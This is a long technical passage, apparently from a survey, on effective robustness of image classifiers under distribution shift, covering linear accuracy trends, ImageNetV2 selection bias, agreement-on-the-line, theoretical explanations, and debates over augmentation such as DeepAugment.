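A large test set can also behave like a small one if many of its images are nearly the same. Miller and colleagues simulated this with the task of telling airplanes from cats. They picked some original images from each class and made altered copies until the test set had 10,000 images. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per class, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew into the hundreds. Repetition in the training data did much less harm, and R² was still 0.89 with two originals per class in the training set. Error bars that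 treat all 10,000 images as independent would be far too narrow for a test set with this much repetition.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem when they appear in both the training set and the ID test set. Camera traps take photos in bursts. The first version of iWildCam divided each camera's photos at random, so frames from one burst could land in both sets, and a model could score well on the ID test partly by recognizing the scene. On that version, fine-tuned models all had high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores. They formed an almost vertical band, so no baseline function could predict much from their ID scores. The current version splits the photos by date, and its results show the clearer trends in the table. Some other settings also differed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause of the change.

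### The bias in ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 has one of the tightest linear fits, although its images don't match the original ones as intended. Engstrom and colleagues found that the selection frequencies Recht's team matched were too noisy.

In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues work out how far such matching falls short. If n workers judge each image, the true selection frequencies in the new set are a mixture of two distributions:

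- a share n / (n + c) follows ImageNet's distribution, as intended;
- a share c / (n + c) follows the distribution of the unfiltered Flickr candidates.

The constant c is larger when the candidates' true frequencies differ less from one another. With c = 4, as in the paper's illustration, 29% of the mixture remains at the candidates' lower quality when there are ten workers per image, and 9% when there are 40.

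They also found signs of the bias in Recht and colleagues' original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the model predicts. The size of the correction is less certain because it depends on the statistical method. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new frequencies reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a fuller model of the frequencies gave the final estimate of 3.6.

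None of this changes a ρ computed from the ordinary ImageNetV2 scores, because the baseline models classify the same images. But comparing a corrected OOD accuracy with the uncorrected curve wrongly adds about 8 points to every model's ρ. Anyone who corrects the scores therefore has to correct the baseline models' scores too and refit the line.

The bias affects what ρ means on this test set. Part of the shift is toward pictures that people less often match to their label, so a model may have a positive ρ because it handles such pictures unusually well. The bias also weakens the conclusion that each point gained on ImageNet brings more than a point on new images, since the corrected slope, 1.01 ± 0.09, is compatible with equal gains.

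### Checking for a line without labels

All of these checks need labelled OOD data, which are often expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to look for a line without OOD labels, using agreement between models. Two models agree on an image if they give it the same label, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires only the images.

1. Take many pairs of neural networks and compute each pair's agreement on the ID test set and on the unlabelled OOD images.
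2. Apply the probit to these agreement rates and plot one against the other.
3. Fit a line. If the pairs lie close to it, the networks' accuracies probably lie close to a line too.

Across more than 20 OOD test sets, Baek and colleagues found that agreement had a tight linear fit on the same shifts where accuracy did, and a loose fit on the others. The two lines also had nearly the same slope and intercept, but only for neural networks. When the fit is tight, the agreement line can therefore be used in place of the accuracy line, and it predicted OOD accuracy with an average error of at most 2 points.

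In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the agreement method against nine others for predicting OOD accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. For each dataset they computed the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order. The agreement method exceeded 0.7, their threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method, but it failed badly on some of the rest. The table shows these rank correlations beside Baek and colleagues' fits.

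| OOD data | Accuracy line: slope, R² | Agreement line: slope, R² | Rank correlation (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, 0.997 | 0.972, 0.993 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | 0.952, 0.998 | 0.954, 0.995 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, 0.999 | 0.857, 0.997 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.999 | 0.839, 0.996 | 0.807 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, 0.738 | 0.411, 0.424 | 0.508 |
| Camelyon17 (tumor tissue from a new hospital) | 0.373, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.226 | −0.637 |

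On Camelyon17, the method tended to rank the worse models higher. A user could have spotted the problem there, and on iWildCam, from the loose fit of the agreement line. The method also did poorly on ImageNet-A, where the accuracy trend bends sharply, with a rank correlation of 0.197.

Agreement seems useful for testing whether a line exists for neural networks, but it is not precise enough to replace a labelled baseline when ρ is small. For a model with 76% ID accuracy, Baek and colleagues' accuracy line for ImageNetV2 predicts 64.0% OOD accuracy, and their agreement line predicts 66.0%. That 2-point difference is larger than the ρ of the Instagram-trained networks. On CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes differ by more than chance would explain, the two lines' predictions at 95% ID accuracy are 4 points apart.

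Labels are also necessary for the model under test, because estimating its OOD accuracy from the agreement line assumes that it behaves like the other networks, which is what ρ is used to check.

### What to disclose about a baseline

Miller and colleagues ask papers to report both ID and OOD performance and to show the new model in a scatter plot with other relevant models. A plot reveals a bend, a second line or a gap in the baseline range that a single ρ would hide. To let others recompute and judge the value, a paper should also give:

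- the list of baseline models, with their training data, any pre-training, and settings such as weight decay and data augmentation;
- the rule for deciding which techniques count as ordinary training;
- the number of images in each test set, the classes kept, and how the ID test set was separated from the training data;
- the performance measure and the scale of the fit (logit or probit);
- the slope, the intercept, the range of ID scores and the standard deviation of the baseline residuals.

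If fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch are both defensible baselines, the paper should report ρ against each. If ρ changes sign between the two, as it can on iWildCam, that change matters more to the reader than the exact size of either value.

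## Why the accuracies fall on a line, and when they do not

Fitting a baseline function makes sense only if a model's ID accuracy largely determines its OOD accuracy. On many shifts it does, with R² above 0.99, but the definition of effective robustness does not guarantee this. Several partial explanations of the line matter in practice because they imply different interpretations of a model that lies above it and help explain why some shifts have no usable line.

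### Bounds from domain-adaptation theory

Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one distribution and work on another. Its classical results limit how far apart a model's two accuracies can be:

|acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where D and D′ are the ID and OOD distributions and d is a distance between them. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. On a scatter plot, the bound is a band around the diagonal y = x, where OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy.

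Miller and colleagues point out that such a bound predicts OOD accuracy precisely only if it requires ID and OOD accuracy to be nearly equal. Real models have predictable OOD accuracy even though it is far below their ID accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 reproduction, the random-features model lost 12.5 points. A bound that holds for this model must allow a difference of at least 12.5 points, so a model with 95% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 82.5% to 100%. The fitted curve predicts about 88%, and all four CIFAR-10 models in the table of original and new scores lie within a point of the curve.

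The bounds are correct, but they cover every classifier in a large class, including many that nobody would train. Explaining why the accuracies of the classifiers people do train fall on a line requires further assumptions about the models, the shift or both.

### Easy and hard images

Recht and colleagues suggested a simple explanation when they built a new test set for CIFAR-10. They assumed that some images are easy and others hard, that the new test set has a larger share of hard ones, and that a model's accuracy on hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on easy ones. A model's accuracy on each test set is then a linear function of its accuracy on easy images, so the two test accuracies are linearly related. They meant this only as an illustration. It gives a straight line only for raw accuracies, whereas the observed trends are straighter after probit scaling.

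Their ImageNet study replaced the two kinds of image with a continuous scale of hardness. It assumes that each image's hardness h is drawn from a normal distribution, and that a model with skill s classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − h), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If hardness has mean m and variance v on a test set, the model's accuracy on that set is Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v)). The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on each test set, so plotting one probit against the other for different models gives points on a line.

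This gives the right scale, but it assumes that one number describes a model on both test sets, which is nearly the same as assuming what needs to be explained. Miller and colleagues also object that nobody knows what hardness corresponds to in real images.

### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues start from the data instead. Their model has two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers. In the ID data, the examples of class y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction, so the classes form two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The shift changes the mean and the spread:

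μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α rescales the old mean, γ rescales the spread, Δ is a unit vector in a random direction, and β is the size of the move in that direction. This β is different from the baseline function β(x).

A linear classifier with weights θ assigns x to a class by the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx. We can derive its accuracies in distribution and under shift in four steps.

1. The classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. In the ID data this quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
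2. The probability of a positive value is acc_ID = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), so probit(acc_ID) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).
3. The same calculation with μ′ and σ′ gives probit(acc_OOD) = θᵀ(αμ + βΔ) / (γσ‖θ‖).
4. Separating the two parts of the sum gives

probit(acc_OOD) = (α/γ)·probit(acc_ID) + β·θᵀΔ / (γσ‖θ‖).

Without the last term, every linear classifier would lie exactly on a line with slope α/γ. The last term depends on how far θ points in the direction of the shift. If the classifier learned only from ID data, θ is independent of Δ, and θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ behaves like a single coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√d, which is tiny when d is large. Miller and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation from the line is at most

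(β/(γσ))·√(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

For N classifiers at once, 2N/δ replaces 2/δ. The limit grows slowly with N. At δ = 0.05, the limit for 100 classifiers is 1.5 times the limit for one.

In their simulation, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ is about 0.032 and d is 100,000, so the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. The last term is typically about 0.05 in size, or 1.3 percentage points at this accuracy. The simulated linear classifiers followed the predicted line closely, as did nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests, which the theorem does not cover.

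The clouds don't have to be round. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) restates the result for data with any covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the shift multiplies the mean by α and the whole covariance matrix by γ², every linear classifier lies exactly on the line with slope α/γ.

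The intercept is one clear mismatch between the Gaussian model and real data. The model's line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, which is chance level for two classes, but Andreassen and colleagues' fit predicts only 38% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 50% on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues intended their model to produce some of the same behavior from simple assumptions, not to describe real images.

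### How a classifier gets above the line

If the baseline is the line with slope α/γ, effective robustness comes entirely from the last term, and ρ is positive when the cosine between θ and Δ is positive. With the simulation's settings, a cosine of only 0.02, which means the two vectors are almost perpendicular, raises the OOD accuracy of the 90% classifier from 81.5% to 88.7%, so ρ is +7.2 points. But a cosine of 0.02 is more than six times what chance typically produces, so the classifier almost certainly carries information about the shift.

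Pre-training data may provide information about Δ. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution to the training data of logistic regression classifiers. The mean of this distribution was the OOD mean plus another random displacement. OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and the classifiers roughly followed a separate line for each amount of extra data. A similar effect may explain why pre-trained models and models trained from scratch follow separate lines on iWildCam. Picking the best of many classifiers by its score on the OOD test set can also introduce information about Δ.

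An adversary who knows θ can use the same term to lower accuracy. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues chose a shift of length 0.03 pointing directly against one classifier's weights. With the settings above, this shift would reduce the 90% classifier's OOD accuracy to about 66%. Accuracies also depart from the line on real adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks classify at most 10% of images correctly under a common attack, while a network trained to resist it classified about 65% correctly under the attack and 91% on unaltered images.

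Outside the Gaussian model, a classifier can have a positive ρ without any information about the shift. Miller and colleagues show this by mixing a good classifier with random guesses. For example, a CIFAR-10 model on Andreassen and colleagues' logit curve with 95% ID accuracy has 87.8% OOD accuracy. If each of its answers has a 50% chance of being replaced with a random guess among the ten classes, the accuracies fall to 52.5% and 48.9%. The curve predicts only 40.4% OOD accuracy at 52.5% ID accuracy, so ρ is +8.5 points, even though the mixture is useless and its τ is about −39 points.

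### Similar errors

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from the observation that when a weaker model classifies an image correctly, a stronger model usually does too. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data or the form of the classifiers. The dominance probability is the share of all images that the weaker model classifies correctly and the stronger model gets wrong. If a model with 60% accuracy and a model with 70% accuracy made errors independently, it would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. Among 66 ImageNet models, every pair had a dominance probability below 9%, and 76% of the pairs were below 5%.

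To see how this leads to a line, consider three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. Suppose each stronger model gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The 70% model then also gets right a group of images that the 60% model misses, making up 10% of the test set, and the 80% model adds another group of 10%. If these groups make up 11% and 12% of the shifted test set, OOD accuracy rises by 11 points from the first model to the second and by 12 points from the second to the third. The middle model is then half a point below the straight line through the other two. Images that all three models get right, or all get wrong, affect the three accuracies equally, so they don't change how far the middle model is from that line.

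The argument therefore also depends on the shift changing the sizes of such groups by similar factors. Mania and Sra checked this for all 274,560 relevant patterns of right and wrong answers among triples of the 66 models. With an allowance of less than one percentage point, no pattern's share fell by more than 31% or rose by more than 38% between ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

Neither condition alone is enough to keep the accuracies close to a line. Mania and Sra construct a case with perfectly ordered models and an unrestricted shift, where ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% become 50%, 90% and 90%. If the models' errors are independent and the shift is no larger than the one to ImageNetV2, the same ID accuracies can become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16 points below the line through the other two. When both conditions hold, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from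 that line, or 8.4 points if the dominance probabilities can reach 5%.

These limits are much looser than the observed trend. None of the 66 models is more than 4.4 points from a straight line through the raw accuracies, or more than 1 point from the probit line. Mania and Sra's argument explains why the models lie roughly on a line, but not why they lie so close to it that a ρ of one or two points stands out. The guarantee is even weaker for CIFAR-10.1, because the share of some rare patterns more than doubles. Yet the observed line is just as tight. Mania and Sra also found that two straight pieces fit the ImageNet models almost as well as the probit line (R² of 0.997 against 0.998), so the probit scale may have no deeper significance here.

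In this account, a model can leave the line because the images that it gets right and others get wrong become much more common under the shift. It can also land above or below the line because its errors are unlike those of earlier models. The coin-flipping classifier, for example, leaves the line because it fails on many images that even weak models get right. Mania and Sra guess that unusual errors also explain the robustness of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, but they did not test this.

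### What the explanations assume and cover

| | Gaussian model (Miller and colleagues) | Similar errors (Mania and Sra) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the shift | It rescales the mean and spread of normal data and moves the mean in a random direction | It changes the share of each pattern of right and wrong answers by a limited factor |
| Assumption about the models | Linear, with weights independent of the shift direction | Stronger models get right nearly everything that weaker ones do |
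| Tasks covered | Two classes | Any number of classes |
| Result | A slope of α/γ on the probit scale, with very small deviations in high dimensions | A roughly straight line, with no prediction of its slope |
| Meaning of a positive ρ | The weights carry information about the shift | The model's errors are unusual, or the images it gains on become more common |

Researchers can check Mania and Sra's conditions on real models, but this requires labelled OOD data, with which they could plot the accuracies directly. The conditions also don't explain why models make such similar errors, which could be due to shared training data, similar designs or something else. The Gaussian model's assumptions are less realistic, but changing them gives testable predictions about when the line should fail.

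Other theory suggests that no single mechanism produces all the lines. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) studied linear models that differ in the amount of training data or in the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. As these settings vary, OOD error rises and falls with ID error. For classification, they obtained a straight line on a transformed scale when the shift rescales the features. For regression with squared error, a line can arise for a different reason, for instance because the features of one distribution lie within the subspace occupied by those of the other. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) had already predicted a linear relationship, and its slope, for regression models with more parameters than training examples.

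LeJeune and colleagues also found that different classes of models follow different curves, which is another reason to expect some baselines to depend on the choice of models. None of these results predicts whether accuracies on a new set of real images will fall on a line, so this still needs checking. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradual image changes, still found that ID and OOD accuracy were correlated. In one family of networks, the larger ones did better on the changed images only because their ID accuracy was higher.

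### Camelyon17

A baseline function gives one prediction for each ID accuracy. If the trend bends, a different function can follow it. If models with the same ID accuracy have widely different OOD accuracies, no function of ID accuracy can predict them. (A trend can also slope downward when models rely on spurious features, which predict the label in the ID data but not in the OOD data.)

On Camelyon17, the accuracies scatter widely. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumor. The training and ID test patches come from three hospitals, and the OOD patches come from a fourth, with different staining and imaging. Among the models that Miller and colleagues tested, those with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

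They tried several remedies. The table shows the R² of the linear fit for single training runs and for accuracies averaged over ten runs, where they report both.

| Training | Single runs | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped early using ID data | – | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped early using other OOD data | – | 0.46 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
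| With color changes that imitate differences between hospitals | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging did not reduce the scatter among the ordinary models, so luck in individual training runs cannot be its main cause. One possible cause is the small number of tissue slides. The OOD test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide look alike.

For ordinary models on Camelyon17, ρ is effectively undefined. The formula still returns a number, but models with 95% ID accuracy have no typical OOD accuracy to compare against. If the fitted curve predicted 75% OOD accuracy for them, their ρ values would range from −25 to +20 percentage points. A baseline of models trained with the color changes would be more stable, but ρ would then measure improvement over that technique rather than over ordinary models. Those models also all had high ID accuracy, so the fit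 would be of little use for judging weaker ones.

### Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10

Adding random noise to images also breaks the linear trend, as moving to a new hospital does. The Gaussian model can explain this. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, but isotropic noise adds the same variance in every direction, so it changes the shape of the covariance matrix as well as its scale. A classifier that relies on directions with little natural variation then loses far more accuracy than one that relies on directions with a lot.

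Suppose the data have a variance of 0.5 in most directions and 0.005 in a few, and noise adds a variance of 0.125 in every direction. The variance rises by a factor of 1.25 in the high-variance directions and 26 in the low-variance ones. If a linear classifier uses only one of these two groups of directions, the probit of its accuracy is divided by the square root of that group's factor. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy therefore gets 87% on the noisy data if it uses only the high-variance directions, and 60% if it uses only the low-variance ones.

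To test this explanation, Miller and colleagues evaluated the same CIFAR-10 models on two kinds of noise of similar strength. R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. Covariance therefore seems to explain much of the departure from a line. It cannot explain all of it, because many of the same image corruptions give straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues don't know why.

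Effective robustness is unstable under isotropic noise. At an R² of 0.44, a typical residual is 75% as large as the standard deviation of the OOD scores, compared with 26% at 0.93. The value of ρ also depends on the training settings of the baseline models. In Miller and colleagues' simulations, the linear classifiers that did well under this shift were trained with a stronger penalty on the squared size of their weights, so they would have a positive ρ without having learned anything about the noise. Using a different function of ID accuracy would not fix this problem. In the linear model, adding a second predictor that records how much each classifier relies on the quiet directions would fix it, but deep networks have no equally simple counterpart.

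Kim and colleagues restored the line with test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled images it has to classify, for example by recomputing the averages it uses to normalize its internal values. Without adaptation, the average cosine similarity between ID and noisy data, measured on the features just before the final linear classifier, was 0.69 for the class means and 0.75 for the covariances. With adaptation, the similarities were 0.99 and 0.97, so the shift had become almost a pure change of scale. The Gaussian model then predicted a slope of 0.75, and the fitted slope was 0.76.

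Adaptation also raised the R² for accuracy on Camelyon17 from 0.33 to 0.97. A baseline can therefore be used on both shifts, but only to compare adapted networks with one another. In-distribution accuracy still does not reliably predict OOD accuracy for a network that has not adapted to the OOD images.

### ImageNet-A

The ImageNet-A trend bends because the dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Mania and Sra observed that weaker models get few images right that a stronger model gets wrong. The selection therefore removed most of the images that weaker models classify correctly, which leaves them near chance. If a weaker model never got an image right that a stronger model got wrong, every model weaker than that ResNet-50 would score zero. More accurate models get some of the selected images right, so the trend turns upward at ResNet-50's accuracy.

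The same thing can happen with text. Taori and colleagues point to Swag, a test of commonsense inference whose creators also filtered out examples that existing models could solve. The best model scored 59% when the test appeared, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. This kind of filtering can produce a test that is hard mainly for the models that existed at the time.

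ρ can be corrected here because ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy on both sides of the bend. Taori and colleagues' two-piece baseline function follows the trend well enough to use. But where the baseline is steep, ρ needs wide error bars, because an error of half a point in a model's ID accuracy changes its ρ by 4 points or more.

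## Testing whether a robustness technique works

Taori and colleagues devised effective robustness to find out whether techniques that protect classifiers against artificial image changes also help on natural shifts. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The testbed has 78 standard models that define the baseline, 86 models with a robustness intervention and 30 models trained on much more data. These counts come from the paper but add up to 194, not 204. The interventions include special data augmentation, modified architectures and adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it.

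Most of the conditions are synthetic. They include 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, along with four adversarial attacks and a set of images redrawn in artistic styles. Seven are natural shifts. Taori and colleagues call four of these dataset shifts because their images were collected separately from ImageNet. These four are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and single frames from two video collections. Two more use neighboring frames from the same videos, and the last is ImageNet-A.

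### Results on new photographs

On the dataset shifts, most interventions left models close to the baseline curve. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues published the ρ values but not the τ values, so the last column estimates τ to within about a point. I calculated each estimate by adding ρ to the OOD accuracy that Andreassen and colleagues' curve predicts, then subtracting the ordinary network's result.

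| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Approximate τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | −0.8 | – |
| Anti-aliased layers | 76.8 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| AugMix (random chains of simple edits) | 77.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| DeepAugment (distortions made by other networks) | 76.7 | +0.7 | +2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Motion blur | 67.5 | +1.5 | −7 |
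| Adversarial training | 62.4 | +0.5 | −13 |
| Stylized images only | 60.2 | +1.4 | −15 |

The two networks with the highest ρ values lost much of their accuracy on both test sets, so they would be poor choices for classifying ImageNetV2 images. Only DeepAugment has both a positive ρ and a positive τ, but the effect is small. Its ρ is 1.5 points higher than the ordinary network's in the table and only 0.4 points higher than that of the best of the four ordinary ResNet-50s in the testbed.

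Extra training data did somewhat better. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of +2.1, and several networks trained on Instagram photographs reached about +1.5. The most accurate model, EfficientNet-L2 with NoisyStudent training, had a ρ of +1.1, because it lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 that the curve predicted. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23, and five networks pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 classes, which includes those 11,000, had values between −0.3 and −1.4. So neither the number of images nor their source is enough to predict ρ.

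Taori and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of data by training networks on parts of ImageNet. They reduced the number of images per class, and separately trained on 500, 250 and 125 classes, testing all of these networks on the same 125. These changes affected accuracy but not ρ, which rules out a simple effect of quantity for datasets smaller than ImageNet. The experiments are only weak evidence about larger or more varied datasets, because every subset came from the same source as the test images.

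Augmentation did better on one dataset shift, the single frames of YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained on images with JPEG compression artifacts had a ρ of +5.4 and a τ of +6.3 there, and one trained on images with Gaussian noise had +3.6 and +4.0. The baseline fits loosely on this shift, so the ρ values alone would be weak evidence, but τ doesn't depend on the baseline. The benefit did not carry over to ImageNetV2, where the JPEG-trained network had a ρ of −0.2.

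### Why a positive ρ is not enough

Tests on neighboring video frames give the clearest reason to report τ. Two frames a fraction of a second apart look almost the same to a person, but a classifier may label one correctly and the other wrongly. ID accuracy is accuracy on one chosen frame per video. For OOD accuracy, a video counts as correct only if the classifier is right on every similar frame among the 20 nearest to the chosen one.

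Adversarial training ought to help, since it trains a network to keep the same prediction when pixels change slightly. The adversarially trained models did show effective robustness, with ρ averaging +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness, τ, of −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second, so an ordinary ResNet-50 would usually have been the better choice.

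The averages of +6.7 and −8.5 cover different groups of models. For the ResNet-50s alone, the average ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was +4.3. The definitions of the two measures show how +4.3 and −8.5 fit together. If x and x′ are the ID accuracies without and with the technique, then

τ(f′) = [β(x′) − β(x)] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)].

The first bracket is the change in OOD accuracy that the curve predicts from the change in ID accuracy. The second is the change in effective robustness. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the curve, the second bracket is +4.3 and the first must be about −12.8. Adversarial training therefore lowered OOD accuracy by reducing ID accuracy, and the gain in effective robustness offset only about a third of that loss. On YTBB-Robust, the same calculation gives a loss of 4.6 points and a gain of 3.9.

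A technique can be worth developing even when its τ is negative, because a later version may keep the gain in effective robustness while losing less accuracy. NoisyStudent, in which one network labels a large collection of unlabeled images and a second network learns from them, shows that high accuracy and consistency across frames are compatible. The resulting model had a ρ of +2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +7.4 on YTBB-Robust, along with the highest ImageNet accuracy in the testbed. These results can't be credited to the training method alone, because the model also used 300 million additional images.

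### Corruptions and attacks as substitutes for natural shifts

Natural test sets take a lot of work to collect, while anyone can add noise to existing images. If effective robustness to synthetic changes predicted effective robustness to natural ones, researchers could work mostly with synthetic tests. Taori and colleagues checked this by computing each model's effective robustness on both kinds of test and correlating the results across the models outside the baseline group.

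| Natural shift | Correlation with ρ on corruptions | Correlation with ρ on adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

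On ImageNetV2, a correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variance in ρ. On video frames the correlation is 0.84, so synthetic tests can predict ρ in some cases. Adversarial training is still not useful on video, because its τ values there are negative.

Some individual corruptions looked more promising. The correlation between effective robustness to a corruption and ρ on ImageNetV2 was 0.56 for changed brightness and 0.55 for changed color saturation. But ResNet-50s trained on these two corruptions had ρ values of −0.28 and −0.27, hardly different from the −0.36 of a network trained the same way without them. Training on the corruptions did not reproduce whatever made some models good at both tests.

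ID accuracy can also create correlations between results on different robustness tests. In a 2019 study of video frames, Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on color changes and robustness on video. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, the corresponding correlations between effective robustness (ρ) values ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. Taori and colleagues suggest that more accurate models do better on both tests, which raises the correlation when nobody controls for ID accuracy. The two studies also prepared their videos differently, so ID accuracy may not explain the whole difference. Training a network on saturation changes reduced its accuracy loss under those changes from 12 points to 1, but reduced its accuracy loss on video only from 19 points to 18.

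### The dispute over DeepAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues challenged these conclusions with ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, and with a new technique called DeepAugment. DeepAugment passes each training image through a network that normally compresses or sharpens pictures. As it does so, it randomly alters the network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the object, but with strange textures and colors. The classifier trains on the original images and two distorted copies of each.

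Their results for ResNet-50 appear below as accuracies on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Drop (points) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 | – |
| Speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | 54.0 | +1.8 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 51.8 | +5.0 |
| Artistic style transfer | 91.1 | 41.5 | 49.6 | +5.4 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 | +6.1 |
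| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 | +10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 | −4.7 |

The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix gained 10.7 points on renditions with almost no change in ID accuracy. General accuracy therefore cannot explain the gain, and the comparison needs no fitted curve. Hendrycks and colleagues took it as clear evidence against the view that robustness interventions cannot help on natural shifts. (Adversarial training had the smallest drop in the table and the lowest accuracy on renditions, another case where the drop misleads.)

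Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the new models to their testbed and confirmed the effect. The combination had a ρ of +10.2 on a ResNet-50 and +11.2 on a larger ResNeXt-101. Some adversarially trained models also did well. One with extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals had a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7, so not every form of adversarial training has the negative τ shown in the table. Models trained on much more data reached a ρ of up to +29.1, though their data may have included renditions.

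They disputed how far the result generalizes. They found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2. Across models outside the baseline group, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with ρ on ImageNet-R. But the correlation was 0.76 among models with interventions other than adversarial training, which gives Hendrycks and colleagues considerable support on this shift.

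Hendrycks and colleagues' other datasets also limit the case for augmentation. For StreetView StoreFronts, they trained classifiers to recognize types of business from photographs taken in North America and tested them on French shops. The ordinary ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27.2% on the North American photographs to 56.7% on the French ones. DeepAugment raised both error rates, to 30.5% and 59.1%, while AugMix lowered both by about a point. On DeepFashion Remixed, which changes the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes, the gains on shifted images were mostly what the gains on ordinary images would predict.

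Results were more favorable on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on synthetic corruptions, including larger models and pre-training, also helped on these photographs. Since larger models and pre-training also tend to raise in-distribution accuracy, this agreement is weaker evidence than the gain on ImageNet-R.

The two groups' measurements are compatible. Augmentation that distorts texture helps with pictures whose texture is unusual and with some poor-quality images, but it does little for foreign architecture or for new photographs of the same kind of scene. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that synthetic training images can improve accuracy on a natural shift. But a good average score on corruptions doesn't show that a model will have the same advantage on other shifts, as Taori and colleagues correctly point out.

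### When the training images resemble the shift

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) tried to explain more precisely which augmentation helps where. They described images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, such as lighting, while high frequencies are fine detail, including most noise. They trained three CIFAR-10 architectures with no augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise, and used several pruning methods to remove between 50% and 95% of the networks' weights. They fitted a separate probit line for each architecture and type of training. The table gives the average R² of those lines.

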